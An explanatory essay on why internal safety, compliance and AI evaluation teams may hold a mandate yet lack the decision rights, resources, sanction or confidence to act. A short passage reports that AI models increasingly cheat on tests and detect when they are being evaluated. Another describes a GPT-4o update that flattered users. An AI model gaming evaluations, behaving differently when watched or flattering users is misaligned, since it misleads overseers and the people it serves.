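# Why internal safety and compliance teams with a mandate may be unable to act

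## What a team needs besides a mandate

Large companies commonly employ people to keep their products safe or their conduct lawful. Banks have compliance departments, aircraft makers have safety engineers, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have staff who test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Such a group is a *specialist team*, whose members work on safety, compliance, ethics or risk while other people in the firm make and sell the product. The team's *mandate* is the task it has been formally assigned by someone with the authority to do so.

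A mandate sets out what a team must do but doesn't oblige anyone else to act. Nearly everything a specialist team exists to achieve depends on other people, such as engineers who change the product, managers who move a date and executives who accept a cost. Even a team with a clear and generous mandate can therefore press a concern and find that nothing happens. What the team lacks differs from case to case, and outsiders often have trouble seeing it because an organisation chart shows little besides the mandate.

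### What the mandate leaves out

A *decision right* is the formal power to make, delay or block a particular decision. People outside the team that knows most about the risk often hold it. At Cohere, an AI developer, the chief executive delegates the final decision on whether products are safe and ready to the Chief Scientist, according to a company document reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). At OpenAI, a board committee receives information about safety decisions and can reverse them, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' governance (2025).

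Holding a decision right does not guarantee control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers; otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blind could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore controls the choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the boss is so busy that she learns enough about only 20% of matters, and the subordinate learns enough about 70%, he effectively decides 56% of the time without holding the decision right.

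This result may not help specialist teams, even though they usually know more about a danger than the executive above them, because the model has only one subordinate. A product launch normally has at least two groups reporting upward, and the product group makes the proposal, so an overloaded executive who approves whatever reaches her will approve the launch.

*Resources* are staff, money, computing power and time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 papers on people who check AI systems for bias and similar harms, and in more than 120 of them researchers reported that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners managed only surface-level checks for bias and could have gone deeper with more time. They had a mandate. (The figure counts papers, so it does not give the share of companies where this happens.)

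*Access to information* is a separate need because a budget does not provide it. A well-staffed team may be unable to see the training data for the model it has to judge, or the tests that another department ran on it. An engineer in the product group, meanwhile, can know exactly what is wrong but have neither the task nor the time to pursue it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, lists information among resources, but it keeps resources apart from responsibilities. Its signatories commit to defining who is responsible for risk, and separately to resourcing those people and promoting a healthy risk culture. The separate commitments suggest that assigning people responsibility does not ensure that they get staff or a fair hearing.

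*Organisational sanction* is the continuing backing that the people a team depends on show for its work through their actions. "Sanction" here means permission and support, not punishment. The idea comes from action research, in which researchers work with an organisation's members to try to change it. A chief executive who announces a safety team at a company meeting and then never moves a deadline for it has given it a mandate but not sanction. Sanction can also exist without a mandate, as when engineers bring their designs to a colleague whose judgement on privacy they trust and change them when she objects, though nobody assigned her the task.

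A team's *felt capacity to act* is what its members believe they can achieve with their mandate, and at what personal sacrifice. Its *actual capacity to act* is what would change if they pressed their case. A team may believe that a call to the chief executive would stop a launch, then find when it calls that the launch goes ahead. Another may keep quiet about a defect when the product director would have granted a week's delay if asked. A team's beliefs about its capacity are therefore weak evidence of its actual capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some employees of leading AI developers feel executives have lost touch with how severe the safety risks are. This bears directly on felt capacity, but only indirectly on what those executives would do if someone pressed them.

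### The path from finding to change

Six things have to happen for a finding to change practice. Someone must make the finding, report it, and get it to a person who can decide. That person must accept it, someone must carry out the change, and the change must last.

In medicine, Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, similarly described the route from research to patients as a "leaky pipe" with seven steps, from the clinician's awareness of a result to the patient's adherence to the treatment. One step is whether the clinician feels confident of being able to deliver the treatment, which is the same as felt capacity. They argued that losses along the route help explain why clinicians and patients on average routinely follow no more than a third of the recommendations in evidence-based guidelines. Their model starts with published research, whereas a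 specialist team inside a firm has to produce its own finding, often against a deadline.

A team may be unable to make a finding because it lacks time or access. The working conditions of outside evaluators are easier to learn about than those of internal teams. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside evaluators say they sometimes get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. More time would not fix another problem. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when someone is evaluating them.

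*Reporting* fails when people hold back, sometimes out of fear. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's may also pass on less, because a well-informed boss can use the information to overrule him. Outside testers also have future access to consider. Chan pointed out that companies grant it voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". This is unlikely to encourage blunt reports.

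Even when someone writes a report, it may not *reach a person who can decide*. It may stop with a manager who has no say over the launch, be cut to one line in a long summary, or arrive after the decision.

One well-documented case went wrong at the *acceptance* step. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the experienced model designers who tried the update by hand had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update, began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished, and later said that launching it was the wrong call.

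The testers' warning was vague and did not name flattery explicitly, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, so the managers did not override a clear alarm. But the company also used some of its tests of misbehaviour, such as those for deception, more to track progress than to block a launch, so a concern of this type could not formally stop one, whoever raised it. OpenAI has since committed to letting behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

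Once the company in that case had decided, the full rollback took about 24 hours. Carrying out a change can also be slow. In the studies that *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers, companies frequently assigned software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, so an accepted finding may wait a long time for someone to fix the fault.

The change also has to last. The manager who agreed to it may leave, or an exception she made under pressure may become routine. AI models add a technical problem, because a fix to one version has to survive the training of the next. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new training.

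### Fourteen days before launch: an invented case

Suppose an AI developer has an evaluation team of six. The company has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework requires the team to assess every major model before launch. The team gets the model 14 days beforehand. It must report its findings to the product director, and it cannot delay the launch.

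Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, which is neither unusually mean nor generous. The Substack author miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the windows that developers and outside evaluators have disclosed. Among recent models they run from three working days, for the UK's AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.6, to three weeks, for METR with GPT-5. The list also quotes the European code as calling at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. (It leaves out models with no disclosed window, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it.)

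The invented team spends four days getting its tests to run on the new model. On day 9 the model breaks into a practice computer network in 3 of 20 attempts, which its predecessor never did. The result could be an accident of the test set-up or the first sign of a real ability, and it would take another week of runs to tell which. On day 11 the team reports the result to the director in a memo, with the caveat that the ability is only "possible". The director, who has enthusiastic test users and a fixed launch date, launches the model and asks the team to keep investigating.

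The team fulfilled its mandate by assessing the model and reporting what it found. A mandate to assess all severe risks thoroughly would have changed nothing in those two weeks. Access 28 days before launch would have let the team work out what the result of 3 in 20 meant, but the director would still have been free to launch. A right to delay the launch by a week would have given the team the time it needed, though it would have had to invoke that right on thin evidence and defend the decision afterwards. Sanction could have provided the same time without any rule change. If directors at this firm customarily wait until the evaluators are satisfied, the team need only say that it wants another week, though the custom might not survive the next change of director.

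Felt capacity matters before any of this, on day 9. If the team's members doubt that anyone would agree to a week's delay, they may not ask for one, and nobody will find out what the answer would have been.

### How much a weak step costs

An illustration with invented numbers makes the point about mandates more exact. Assume that each of the six steps succeeds or fails independently of the others. The share of findings that end in lasting change is then the product of the six probabilities:

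P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Put five steps at 80% and one, say acceptance, at 20%.

| Situation | Findings that lead to lasting change |
|---|---|
| Five steps at 80%, acceptance at 20% | 6.6% |
| One of the strong steps raised to 100% | 8.2% |
| All five strong steps raised to 100% | 20% |
| Acceptance raised to 80%, nothing else changed | 26% |

Improving a step multiplies the overall probability by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one. Raising a step from 80% to 100% multiplies the overall probability by 1.25, and raising one from 20% to 80% multiplies it by 4. A clearer mandate would most plausibly help with reporting, by removing doubt about who must tell whom, but here that would add at most 1.6 percentage points to the overall probability.

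After studying a US federal programme that struggled in Oakland, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) used this multiplication in *Implementation* to argue that it is amazing that federal programmes work at all. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined their model and concluded that its proof depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how organisations carry things out. The figures in the table have no empirical basis either.

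The weakest assumption is that the steps are independent. A team that has seen two reports rejected may write the third more timidly. Low acceptance would then also weaken reporting, and raising acceptance would help more than the table shows. Persistence can partly make up for low acceptance. A team that can present the same finding three times, with a fresh 20% chance each time, has a 49% chance of getting it accepted, which raises the total to 16%. Even if the steps are not independent, when decision-makers accept only one in five of the findings that reach them, at most one in five can lead to change, however good the mandate, tests and reports become.

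### Why a firm may limit the team's power

The table counts every lost finding as a loss, but some findings are wrong and should be rejected. Specialists can miss dangers, and they can also raise false alarms by overestimating what a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that more time and deeper access would reduce both errors. The paper is about outside evaluators, but an internal team with ten working days and a 3-in-20 result can make the same errors. An internal team may also be too cautious, because people who are blamed for accidents but bear none of the consequences of delay have a reason to say no too often.

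People outside the safety team are also responsible for the product. The European Commission's code describes an arrangement it presumes to be sufficient, in which the executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates. A different executive, who must not run those businesses, supports and monitors them. One plausible reason for the split is that product executives might come to treat safety as somebody else's job if they could leave the final decision to a safety team.

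The effect of a veto on what people tell each other is harder to predict. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to learn the facts, which favours giving specialists the final decision. But if their result about withheld information also holds between neighbouring departments, not just between boss and subordinate, product engineers have reason to share less with a team that has a veto when their aims differ enough from the team's. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the team relies on those engineers for its facts.

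All these arguments are about who should make the final decision. They don't justify a firm giving its safety team a model late or leaving the team's report unread. An executive who makes the final decision depends on good findings at least as much as a team with a veto would. The European code leaves ownership of the risk with executives, and accordingly commits signatories to provide adequate staff, money, information and computing for everyone assigned to help manage it. It also lists room to challenge decisions as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

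## Organisational sanction in action research

The idea of organisational sanction comes from action research, which requires more of people than a survey does. They have to work differently for a while, and often change again when the first attempt doesn't work well, so researchers soon discover whether people will cooperate. Specialist teams depend on the same kind of cooperation whenever they need someone else to act on a finding.

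### Lewin's cycle

The psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term "action research" in his 1946 paper "Action Research and Minority Problems", according to New World Encyclopedia's *Kurt Lewin*. He was working on religious and racial prejudice and wanted studies that would help people reduce it. *Key Journal Article* quotes him as insisting that research that produces only books is not enough, and that research for social practice can be just as scientific as pure research.

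Lewin described action research as a spiral in which people plan a step, take it, and use what they learn from the result to plan the next one. Suppose researchers and machine operators at a factory agree to try a new guard on one production line to reduce hand injuries. They fit it and spend a month counting injuries and watching how the operators use it. They find that the operators take the guard off because it slows them down, which the researchers could not have learnt from injury figures alone. The next step addresses that problem, perhaps with a guard of another shape or a lower hourly target. The operators could also have ended the experiment at any point by leaving the guard off, whatever the factory manager had agreed to.

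In 1947 Lewin divided change into three steps: unfreezing, moving and freezing. Freezing corresponds to the final step from finding to change, which is making the change last. *The Origins of Kurt Lewin's Three Step Model of Change* defends the model against the charge that it is simplistic and traces it to his field theory, which explains behaviour by the forces acting on a person or group. Coghlan (2005), in *Kurt Lewin on re-education*, adds that Lewin's rarely mentioned paper on how people come to think and behave differently also underlies action research.

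### Glacier Metal and its works council

After the Second World War, the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in Britain took up action research and applied ideas from psychoanalysis to it. Researchers in this tradition studied coal miners, nurses and a company in India. *The Work is Alive* (Petriglieri and Petriglieri, 2022) describes their approach, later called systems psychodynamics, as a way to study the unconscious dynamics of groups and organisations, and to advise and teach people about them. One of the Institute's first industrial projects examined relations between groups at every level of the Glacier Metal Company, an engineering firm.

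Elliott Jaques's *The Changing Culture of a Factory* (1951) is a case study of Glacier from April 1948 to November 1950. The firm had a works council, where employee representatives met management. Christian explains in *Full Employee Participation in Policy-Making Through Representative Council (workplace democracy)* that the council settled company policy and managers had the right to do their jobs within it. The managing director, Wilfred Brown, kept to this view. Jaques later gave it up and trusted managers to represent their subordinates, which Christian thinks was a mistake.

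GlobalRO's *Part Four*, the transcript of a 1970 training film by the Glacier Institute of Management, gives the reasoning behind such a council. It uses "policy" to mean any limit on what managers and staff may decide for themselves. For example, a draftsman can design tools as he thinks best but must use metric dimensions, and a union agreement on holidays limits managers in the same way.

The lecturer in the film says a managing director's authority comes from the shareholders, the customers and the employees' representatives. He calls their backing "sanction". Each group can block a change and, in the last resort, close the company. Customers seldom act as a group, but they can stop buying, so he describes the sales department as continuously seeking their sanction for price, quality and delivery times. On this account, a managing director whose board has approved a new shift system still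 lacks an essential sanction if the workforce will not tolerate it.

The film proposes a council of the chief executive and at least one representative of each recognised union or level of staff. Every member can veto a change, and existing arrangements stay in force until all members agree. The council considers an issue only after negotiation at lower levels has failed. Any employee may watch its ordinary meetings. The company publishes the agreed policies, and an employee who thinks a manager has broken one can appeal to successively higher managers. According to *Appeals procedure at the Glacier Metal Company*, industry had, very broadly, never conceded such a right of appeal.

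One character in the film calls all these vetoes a recipe for stalemate. Another replies that their last stalemate was a strike, which lost them three weeks' production and pay, whereas people can go on working while a council argues. The film's claim that such councils greatly improved attitudes elsewhere in industry is weak evidence, because its makers were advocates and the scenes are partly acted. Wellcome Collection's *Glacier Metal Company project notes and papers* lists company proposals from 1952, 1953 and 1956 for revising the firm's policy, which give a better reason to think that the policy needed continuing agreement.

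The managing director already needed employees' cooperation, and the council gave them a formal right to withhold sanction from a decision. Management had a reason to respect this veto because employees could have stopped the factory even without the council. A safety team usually has no comparable threat. If six evaluators at an AI developer stop work, the launch may go ahead sooner, unless a rule requires their approval.

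The rule about existing arrangements would also help a safety team less often than it might seem. If the firm treats a launch as a change, the team can delay it by withholding agreement. But when the team wants a fault fixed in a product already on sale, the fix is the change, and the product group could use the same rule to keep the faulty version.

### Authority from above, from below and from within

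In a chapter on authority, power and leadership, Anton Obholzer, a psychoanalyst in the Tavistock tradition, identifies three sources of authority. Authority from above is delegated by a superior. Authority from below is the sanction of the people being managed. Authority from within is a person's capacity to authorise herself to pursue the organisation's main task. Like the lecturer in the Glacier film, Obholzer attaches authority to a role and power to people. He argues that authority without power weakens management, while power without authority can produce an authoritarian regime.

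The head of a safety team fits this scheme awkwardly. Her mandate comes from above and her own staff may back her completely, but she most needs help from the product engineers, who work alongside her and report to somebody else. For a specialist team, the source of authority that Obholzer calls "below" therefore has to include colleagues it doesn't manage. Authority from within depends partly on whether a team leader feels able to act, so even one with a clear mandate and cooperative colleagues may wait for permission she doesn't need.

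### What counts as sanction

A claim that a team has sanction is incomplete unless it specifies who gives the sanction, for what kind of request, and how much burden they will accept. Those people must regularly do what the team's work requires of them, even when this is slow, expensive or inconvenient. For example, engineers may hand over test logs whenever the safety team asks but refuse to delay a release by a week. The team then has their sanction to collect logs, but not to impose a delay that long.

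A mandate differs from sanction because one person can grant a mandate in a single act, and it stays on paper until someone revokes it. Sanction consists of repeated acts, often by people who had no say in the mandate.

Legitimacy is a belief that the team is entitled to do what it does. NIODA's *Authority* defines authority as the legitimate use of power and raises the possibility that power may be legitimate under a group's own laws even when those laws seem unfair. An engineer can grant privacy reviewers legitimacy without sanction, believing they are entitled to his data records but sending them three weeks late. He can also sanction their work while thinking they are meddlers, answering the same day because their last review spared him an embarrassing leak.

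Sponsorship is the support of one powerful person. It can look like sanction while the sponsor stays, since colleagues cooperate when the chief executive is watching. A speaker in GlobalRO's *Reflections on the Glacier Metal Project* recalls that critics often attributed the system at Glacier to one man's dynamism. He disagrees because he thinks the employees had made the process their own. But he is an admirer looking back, and a better test would be how the council fared after that man had gone.

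### Three invented cases

Suppose a firm that makes hospital software appoints a reviewer who must approve every new use of patient data. In her first year, the engineers release thirty features but ask her to approve only two, because they describe nearly everything they build as a variation on an existing use. She has a mandate and the right to refuse any request, but she lacks sanction. A stronger veto would not help, since the engineers decide which features she reviews.

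The same firm has an engineer whose objections on privacy her colleagues heed, though reviewing designs is not her job. She has sanction but no mandate, which works well until the firm buys a smaller company in another city. She keeps her colleagues' sanction, but the new developers have never heard of her, so they have given her none and release their product without asking her. She has no right to demand their documents, and her manager complains that the reviews already take up too much of her time. If she leaves, the firm has no reason to look for a successor. A mandate would have given her paid time for the work and the right to see the new developers' documents.

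Suppose the reviewer wins the engineers over. Over the next year the firm accepts all forty of her recommendations, none of which takes more than a day to carry out. Then she advises postponing the main product by three weeks. The product director refuses, and the next planning meeting takes place without the reviewer.

The refusal alone doesn't prove that she has lost sanction. Her finding may be wrong, and people who back a team's work can reject a particular recommendation on its merits. Her exclusion from the meeting is much better evidence, because the director has taken away something her work depended on. It is still unclear how much backing she had before. The forty earlier acceptances show that the firm would put up with a day's work. They are equally compatible with a director who would have accepted a three-week delay until money ran short, and with one who would never have accepted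 a delay of any length. The most the firm has ever given up on her advice is a much better guide to what it will do than her success rate.

### Studying one's own employer

Jaques came to Glacier from outside, whereas in *insider action research* a researcher studies an organisation she already belongs to while taking part in its work. David Coghlan and Teresa Brannick wrote a handbook for such researchers, *Doing Action Research in Your Own Organization*. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) adapts the handbook's cycle of diagnosing a problem, planning action, taking action and evaluating the result. It also adopts the handbook's double aim of solving a practical problem and producing knowledge. A change that fails can therefore still make a useful study if the researcher learns why it failed.

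The main advantage of researching one's own employer is access. Companies protect their development processes from outsiders, so a visiting researcher typically has to rely on interviews. An employee can sit in on planning, hear informal objections and see what has become of a decision weeks later.

Being both an employee and a researcher also causes trouble. The researcher arrives with assumptions formed on the job, which Coghlan calls preunderstanding, and may not notice what an outsider would find strange. Her duties can conflict when she wants a new procedure to work as a safety officer but has to record, as a researcher, that colleagues ignore it. Organisational politics is a further difficulty because the people she describes may decide her promotion or have told her things in confidence.

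A manager has to permit an insider study and usually has to release staff for it. Managers are unlikely to do either in firms where nobody backs the specialist team, so insider studies will tend to come from firms where the team already has some organisational sanction.

### A workshop at an AI start-up

Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the start-up in the 2026 study, responsible for its rules on developing and using AI. Papakyriakopoulos supervised the research and had no connection with the company. The company makes software that supports training and tasks in industry, and has about ten people in development and related roles. It was preparing for the European Union's AI Act, whose strictest product requirements apply to uses it classes as high-risk. The company's products were not in those categories, but its leaders decided to prepare anyway.

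The officer had a mandate, and the company was certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that before the study, AI governance existed mainly in the officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely engaged with. They call the gap between company policy and developers' daily practice the "last mile" challenge.

Jarvers first drew 14 requirements from the text of the Act. In two meetings, the chief technology officer approved a workshop, agreed to the research and checked that the requirements were relevant to the developers' work. The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most the leadership would allow. Jarvers fitted it into a two-day strategy session the company had already arranged. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner took part.

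The participants split into three groups, wrote down what they already did about each requirement, and proposed ways to meet it. Then they all placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort. An outside researcher helped run the session and took independent notes, and the participants filled in a survey before and after it. Jarvers and the chief technology officer then drew up a 12-month plan and entered the actions as tickets in the developers' ordinary task system. The study reports in detail on three actions from the first eight weeks.

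| Action | Recorded effort | Result | Value to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a tool that logs what the AI does | about 32 person-hours | In use, and partly meets the logging requirement | High, because it helps them trace customers' errors |
| Check that users know they are dealing with AI | about 2 hours | Existing design judged sufficient and the assessment written down | Little new work, since the design already did this |
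| Draw diagrams of the system's architecture | about 8 hours | Covers part of the required technical documentation | "Negligible" beyond compliance |

The logging tool is poor evidence of sanction, even though it looks like the most impressive result, because the developers were already planning to install it for debugging. When the installation hit a technical problem on its first day, the chief technology officer allowed one more day and warned that further delay could endanger a customer's deadline. The developers finished in time, so the firm did not have to choose between the tool and the customer, which would have been a much harder test.

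The diagrams took a quarter of the time, yet they tell us more about backing for the officer's work. Three developers gave interviews and helped to draw them although they saw almost no benefit for themselves. It was still a cheap favour. The three actions together took about 42 person-hours, while ten people working 40 hours a week put in 3,200 over eight weeks. (The company may have spent further time on actions that the study didn't track in detail.)

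On the chart, the developers rated requirements that helped users or themselves, such as logging and instructions for use, as high impact. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as low impact and high effort because they thought these mainly served auditors and regulators. The researchers accept that outsiders need evidence to oversee a self-interested company, but conclude that developers are likely to treat such requirements as box-ticking.

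This tempts any specialist team that needs its colleagues' goodwill to ask mostly for things the engineers already want. Compliance officers, who have to work for acceptance every day, face the same temptation. A team can build a long record of cooperation this way, but the requests it neglects would then include those that let somebody outside the engineering group check the engineers' work.

The survey answers were encouraging but should be read with caution. One participant wrote that governance now seemed less like "a necessary evil". Four wanted developers and the governance officer to decide on new requirements and carry them out together, and two preferred to be involved in carrying them out. After the workshop, seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The surveys asked for participants' names, and the colleague whose job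 they were assessing collected the answers. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that full anonymity was impossible. They promised to give the employer only aggregated findings, and the company reviewed the manuscript only for confidential information.

The study covered one small firm and had no similar company without a workshop for comparison, so its results cannot establish how often a workshop like this would work or whether this one caused the changes. The chief technology officer supported the project throughout, so the effect of the developers' sanction cannot be separated from that of one executive's sponsorship. In a firm of this size, a concern can also reach the decision-maker in a single conversation, whereas at a large developer it may have to pass through several managers. The researchers set aside the Act's requirements on governance structures and resource allocation,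 which would have raised the question of who can overrule whom. Nobody asked the company to delay a product or give up a customer, so it is unknown whether the officer's backing would have lasted if someone had.

### Whether sanction explains anything

A sceptic may object that the idea of sanction is circular, because observers say a team had sanction if the firm followed its advice and lacked sanction if the firm ignored it. Used this way, the word only renames the outcome. Writers looking back on a famous failure are especially prone to this, because they already know that nobody listened.

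An observer can avoid this problem by recording a judgement of the team's sanction before anyone knows the outcome. That judgement can then turn out to be wrong, as a bank can be wrong when it predicts from a customer's past repayments that they will repay a new loan. Past and future repayments are the same kind of behaviour, but a customer with a perfect record can still default.

The size of a safety team's budget is weaker evidence of the firm's support than whether the budget was cut when the firm last had to save money, and whether the team can spend it without asking the product director. Even if the budget is secure and under the team's control, the firm may be paying for the team mainly because customers or regulators expect one.

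Invitations to meetings are easy to check from calendars and minutes. It matters whether the team attends the meeting that sets a launch date or only a later briefing. Attending the first gives the team a chance to speak before the date is fixed, though the others may already have made up their minds.

The most informative sign is probably how the firm treated the last person who opposed something it badly wanted. An observer can check whether that person still has the same job, access and invitations a year later. There may be only one such case, and she may have left for reasons of her own. If nobody has ever objected, the silence is hard to interpret. The characters in the Glacier film disagree about a similar silence among shareholders, who rarely use their power. One calls that power a myth, while another thinks its disuse shows that most boards keep their shareholders reasonably content.

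Before the workshop produced anything, the start-up's chief technology officer had approved it and had a place in the strategy session, and the company was paying staff to attend. An observer could have predicted from this that the company would carry out requests that demanded little of it, as it did. There was little basis for predicting how it would respond to a more demanding request, because the study reports no earlier case of the company dealing with an objector.

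A proper test would need many firms. Researchers would record the three signs at each firm: whether the specialist team had a secure budget, whether it had a place at the deciding meeting, and whether the last person to object was treated well. They would then wait until the team asked for something costly and compare the firms' answers, ideally among requests that independent experts considered equally well founded. If teams with all three signs were refused as often as teams with none, sanction measured this way would have no predictive value.

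## Whether the team believes it can act

Researchers could not run that test at a firm whose team never asks it to make a significant sacrifice. People often don't make requests they expect to be refused, so what a firm concedes depends partly on what the team believed beforehand. A team's sense of whether it can act combines a belief about what it can achieve with a belief about how much its members will suffer for trying.

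### Where the belief comes from

In *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued that a person's power at work depends mainly on whether their position gives them information, resources and support. People in positions without these tend to become cautious and cling to rules, and observers then mistake the effects of the job for a character flaw.

An organisation's structure doesn't fully determine whether its employees feel able to act. As the management researcher Gretchen Spreitzer explains in *Empowerment*, some employees who receive power, information and rewards still feel powerless, while others who lack all three feel and act as if they had them. In *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace*, Spreitzer (1995) tested a measure of this feeling with four components. *Meaning* is the fit between the job and a person's values. *Competence* is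 her belief that she can do the job well. *Self-determination* is her sense of choice over how she works, and *impact* is her sense that she influences what the organisation does.

A safety team can easily score high on three of Spreitzer's four components of psychological empowerment and low on the fourth, impact. Its members may care about the work, know they are good at it and choose their own tests, yet doubt that any result would change a launch date. Scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2 out of 7 would average 5, which looks healthy. That average would be misleading, since Spreitzer holds that a person who lacks any one component will feel only limited empowerment.

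*Impact* may also develop later than the others. *Psychological empowerment as a multidimensional construct*, a study of 160 nurses, found that self-determination came before impact. The result held a year later in part of the sample, after a job redesign. A safety team can't count on the same progression. A nurse can often see how her decisions affect a patient, but an evaluator who chooses her own tests still needs somebody else to act on the results.

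### Psychological safety and courage

Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, popularised the term *psychological safety* for a shared belief that members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake, without being humiliated. It overlaps with the part of felt capacity that concerns personal risk. Ethical Systems' *Speak up and call out culture* distinguishes workplaces where speaking up is dangerous from those where it is useless, and a team may face only the second problem. If a director warmly thanks the evaluators for every memo and still launches on schedule every time, they will feel safe but powerless. Members can also trust one another completely and still be afraid to raise a concern with the product director.

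Courage is a willingness to act despite the personal consequences one expects. Two evaluators may agree that an objection will probably fail and will annoy their manager, yet only one of them may raise it. Her courage gets the objection heard, but it doesn't make the director more likely to agree.

### Four combinations of belief and fact

A team's belief about its capacity can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

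| | The firm would act if asked | The firm would not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The team believes it would** | Justified confidence | Confidence that fails at the first test |
| **The team doubts it** | Powers left unused | Justified resignation |

The invented evaluation team, which has 14 days before launch and wants an extra week, could be in any of the four cases. If it stays silent, it could be in either case in the bottom row. If it is confident that it can get the extra week, it could be in either case in the top row, and it won't know which until it asks.

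In Spreitzer's example of how confidence can fail, a manager tells employees that they are empowered without explaining what he means. One of them makes a decision that used to need approval, and the manager, who only wanted more ideas, reacts badly. The employee goes back to working as before. Her lack of confidence has become justified resignation, because her low expectations are now accurate.

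The same team can be in different cells for different requests. The team may correctly expect the director to wait a day but wrongly expect him to wait a month, so a useful survey has to ask about a particular request. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) includes separate statements on whether respondents can voice their ethical views effectively, whether processes exist for handling concerns, and whether institutions would respond. Those statements concern computing in general, but the invented firm could ask its evaluators whether the director would wait a week if a model broke into a practice network in 3 of 20 attempts.

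It could put the same question to the director separately. If the evaluators say no and he says yes, they may have a power they aren't using. But a promise about a hypothetical launch is easy to make, so his past concessions, including those to other departments, are better evidence.

The team's reasons for believing it cannot act also help show whether it is right. Members who are right should be able to name requests that the firm refused, with dates and a rough idea of the cost. Members who could act but don't are more likely to cite rumours or the habits of a manager who has since left.

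A team's beliefs about its power can also change how much power it has. Spreitzer reports that employees who feel empowered go on to shape their workplaces in ways that give them more power. A team that never exercises a right seems likely to lose it in practice, because colleagues will start to plan launches as though the right didn't exist.

### When speaking up seems worth it

A simple model shows how the two parts of felt capacity work together. A person speaks when

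p × V > c

where *p* is the chance of success as she sees it, *V* is what success is worth to her and *c* is the personal cost of speaking, which she pays whether or not she succeeds. Put the value at 100 and the cost at 10. With a 5% chance, speaking is worth 5 to her and she stays silent. With a 20% chance it is worth 20 and she speaks. The break-even point is 10%.

With the invented figures used earlier for the path from finding to change, she is very close to that point. Once she has reported a finding, four steps remain. If acceptance is 20% likely and the other three steps are 80% likely each, her chance of success is 10.2%, which is just enough for her to speak. If she thinks acceptance is only 15% likely, the chance drops to 7.7% and she keeps quiet. The firm then loses the whole report because she is slightly more pessimistic about the director.

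The two parts call for different remedies. Legal protection can reduce the risk to people who report, but it doesn't make a hopeless request more likely to succeed. Elizabeth Morrison, who studies silence at work, makes the same distinction in an interview with the Financial Services Culture Board. She says people speak up when they widely believe that it is both effective and safe.

Employees who stay silent cite both fear of the consequences and doubt that speaking up would help. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and the reason they heard most often was fear of a negative label that would damage relationships. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to NYU Stern's summary of the research (2015). One man in information systems raised a concern about some policies and was told to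 shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He let the matter drop because he couldn't afford to risk his job.

People also learn from what happens to others, and often draw the wrong conclusion. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues connect the two events, the story spreads, and soon everyone believes that the firm punishes dissent. Similarly, employees who see a few suggestions ignored may conclude that managers ignore all of them. A safety team is particularly prone to this mistake because it may raise only one or two serious objections a year, so a single bad experience can settle its opinion.

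Morrison and Milliken argue that many managers fear criticism from below and attribute it to self-interest or ignorance. Employees notice and stop offering it, and senior managers can then mistake their silence for agreement. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

The model assumes that people weigh up whether to speak. Often they don't. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. In a passage that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes, they write that reluctance sometimes feels less like fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness". A summary of their paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of these beliefs:

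- The boss will take criticism of a project or procedure personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up harms careers.

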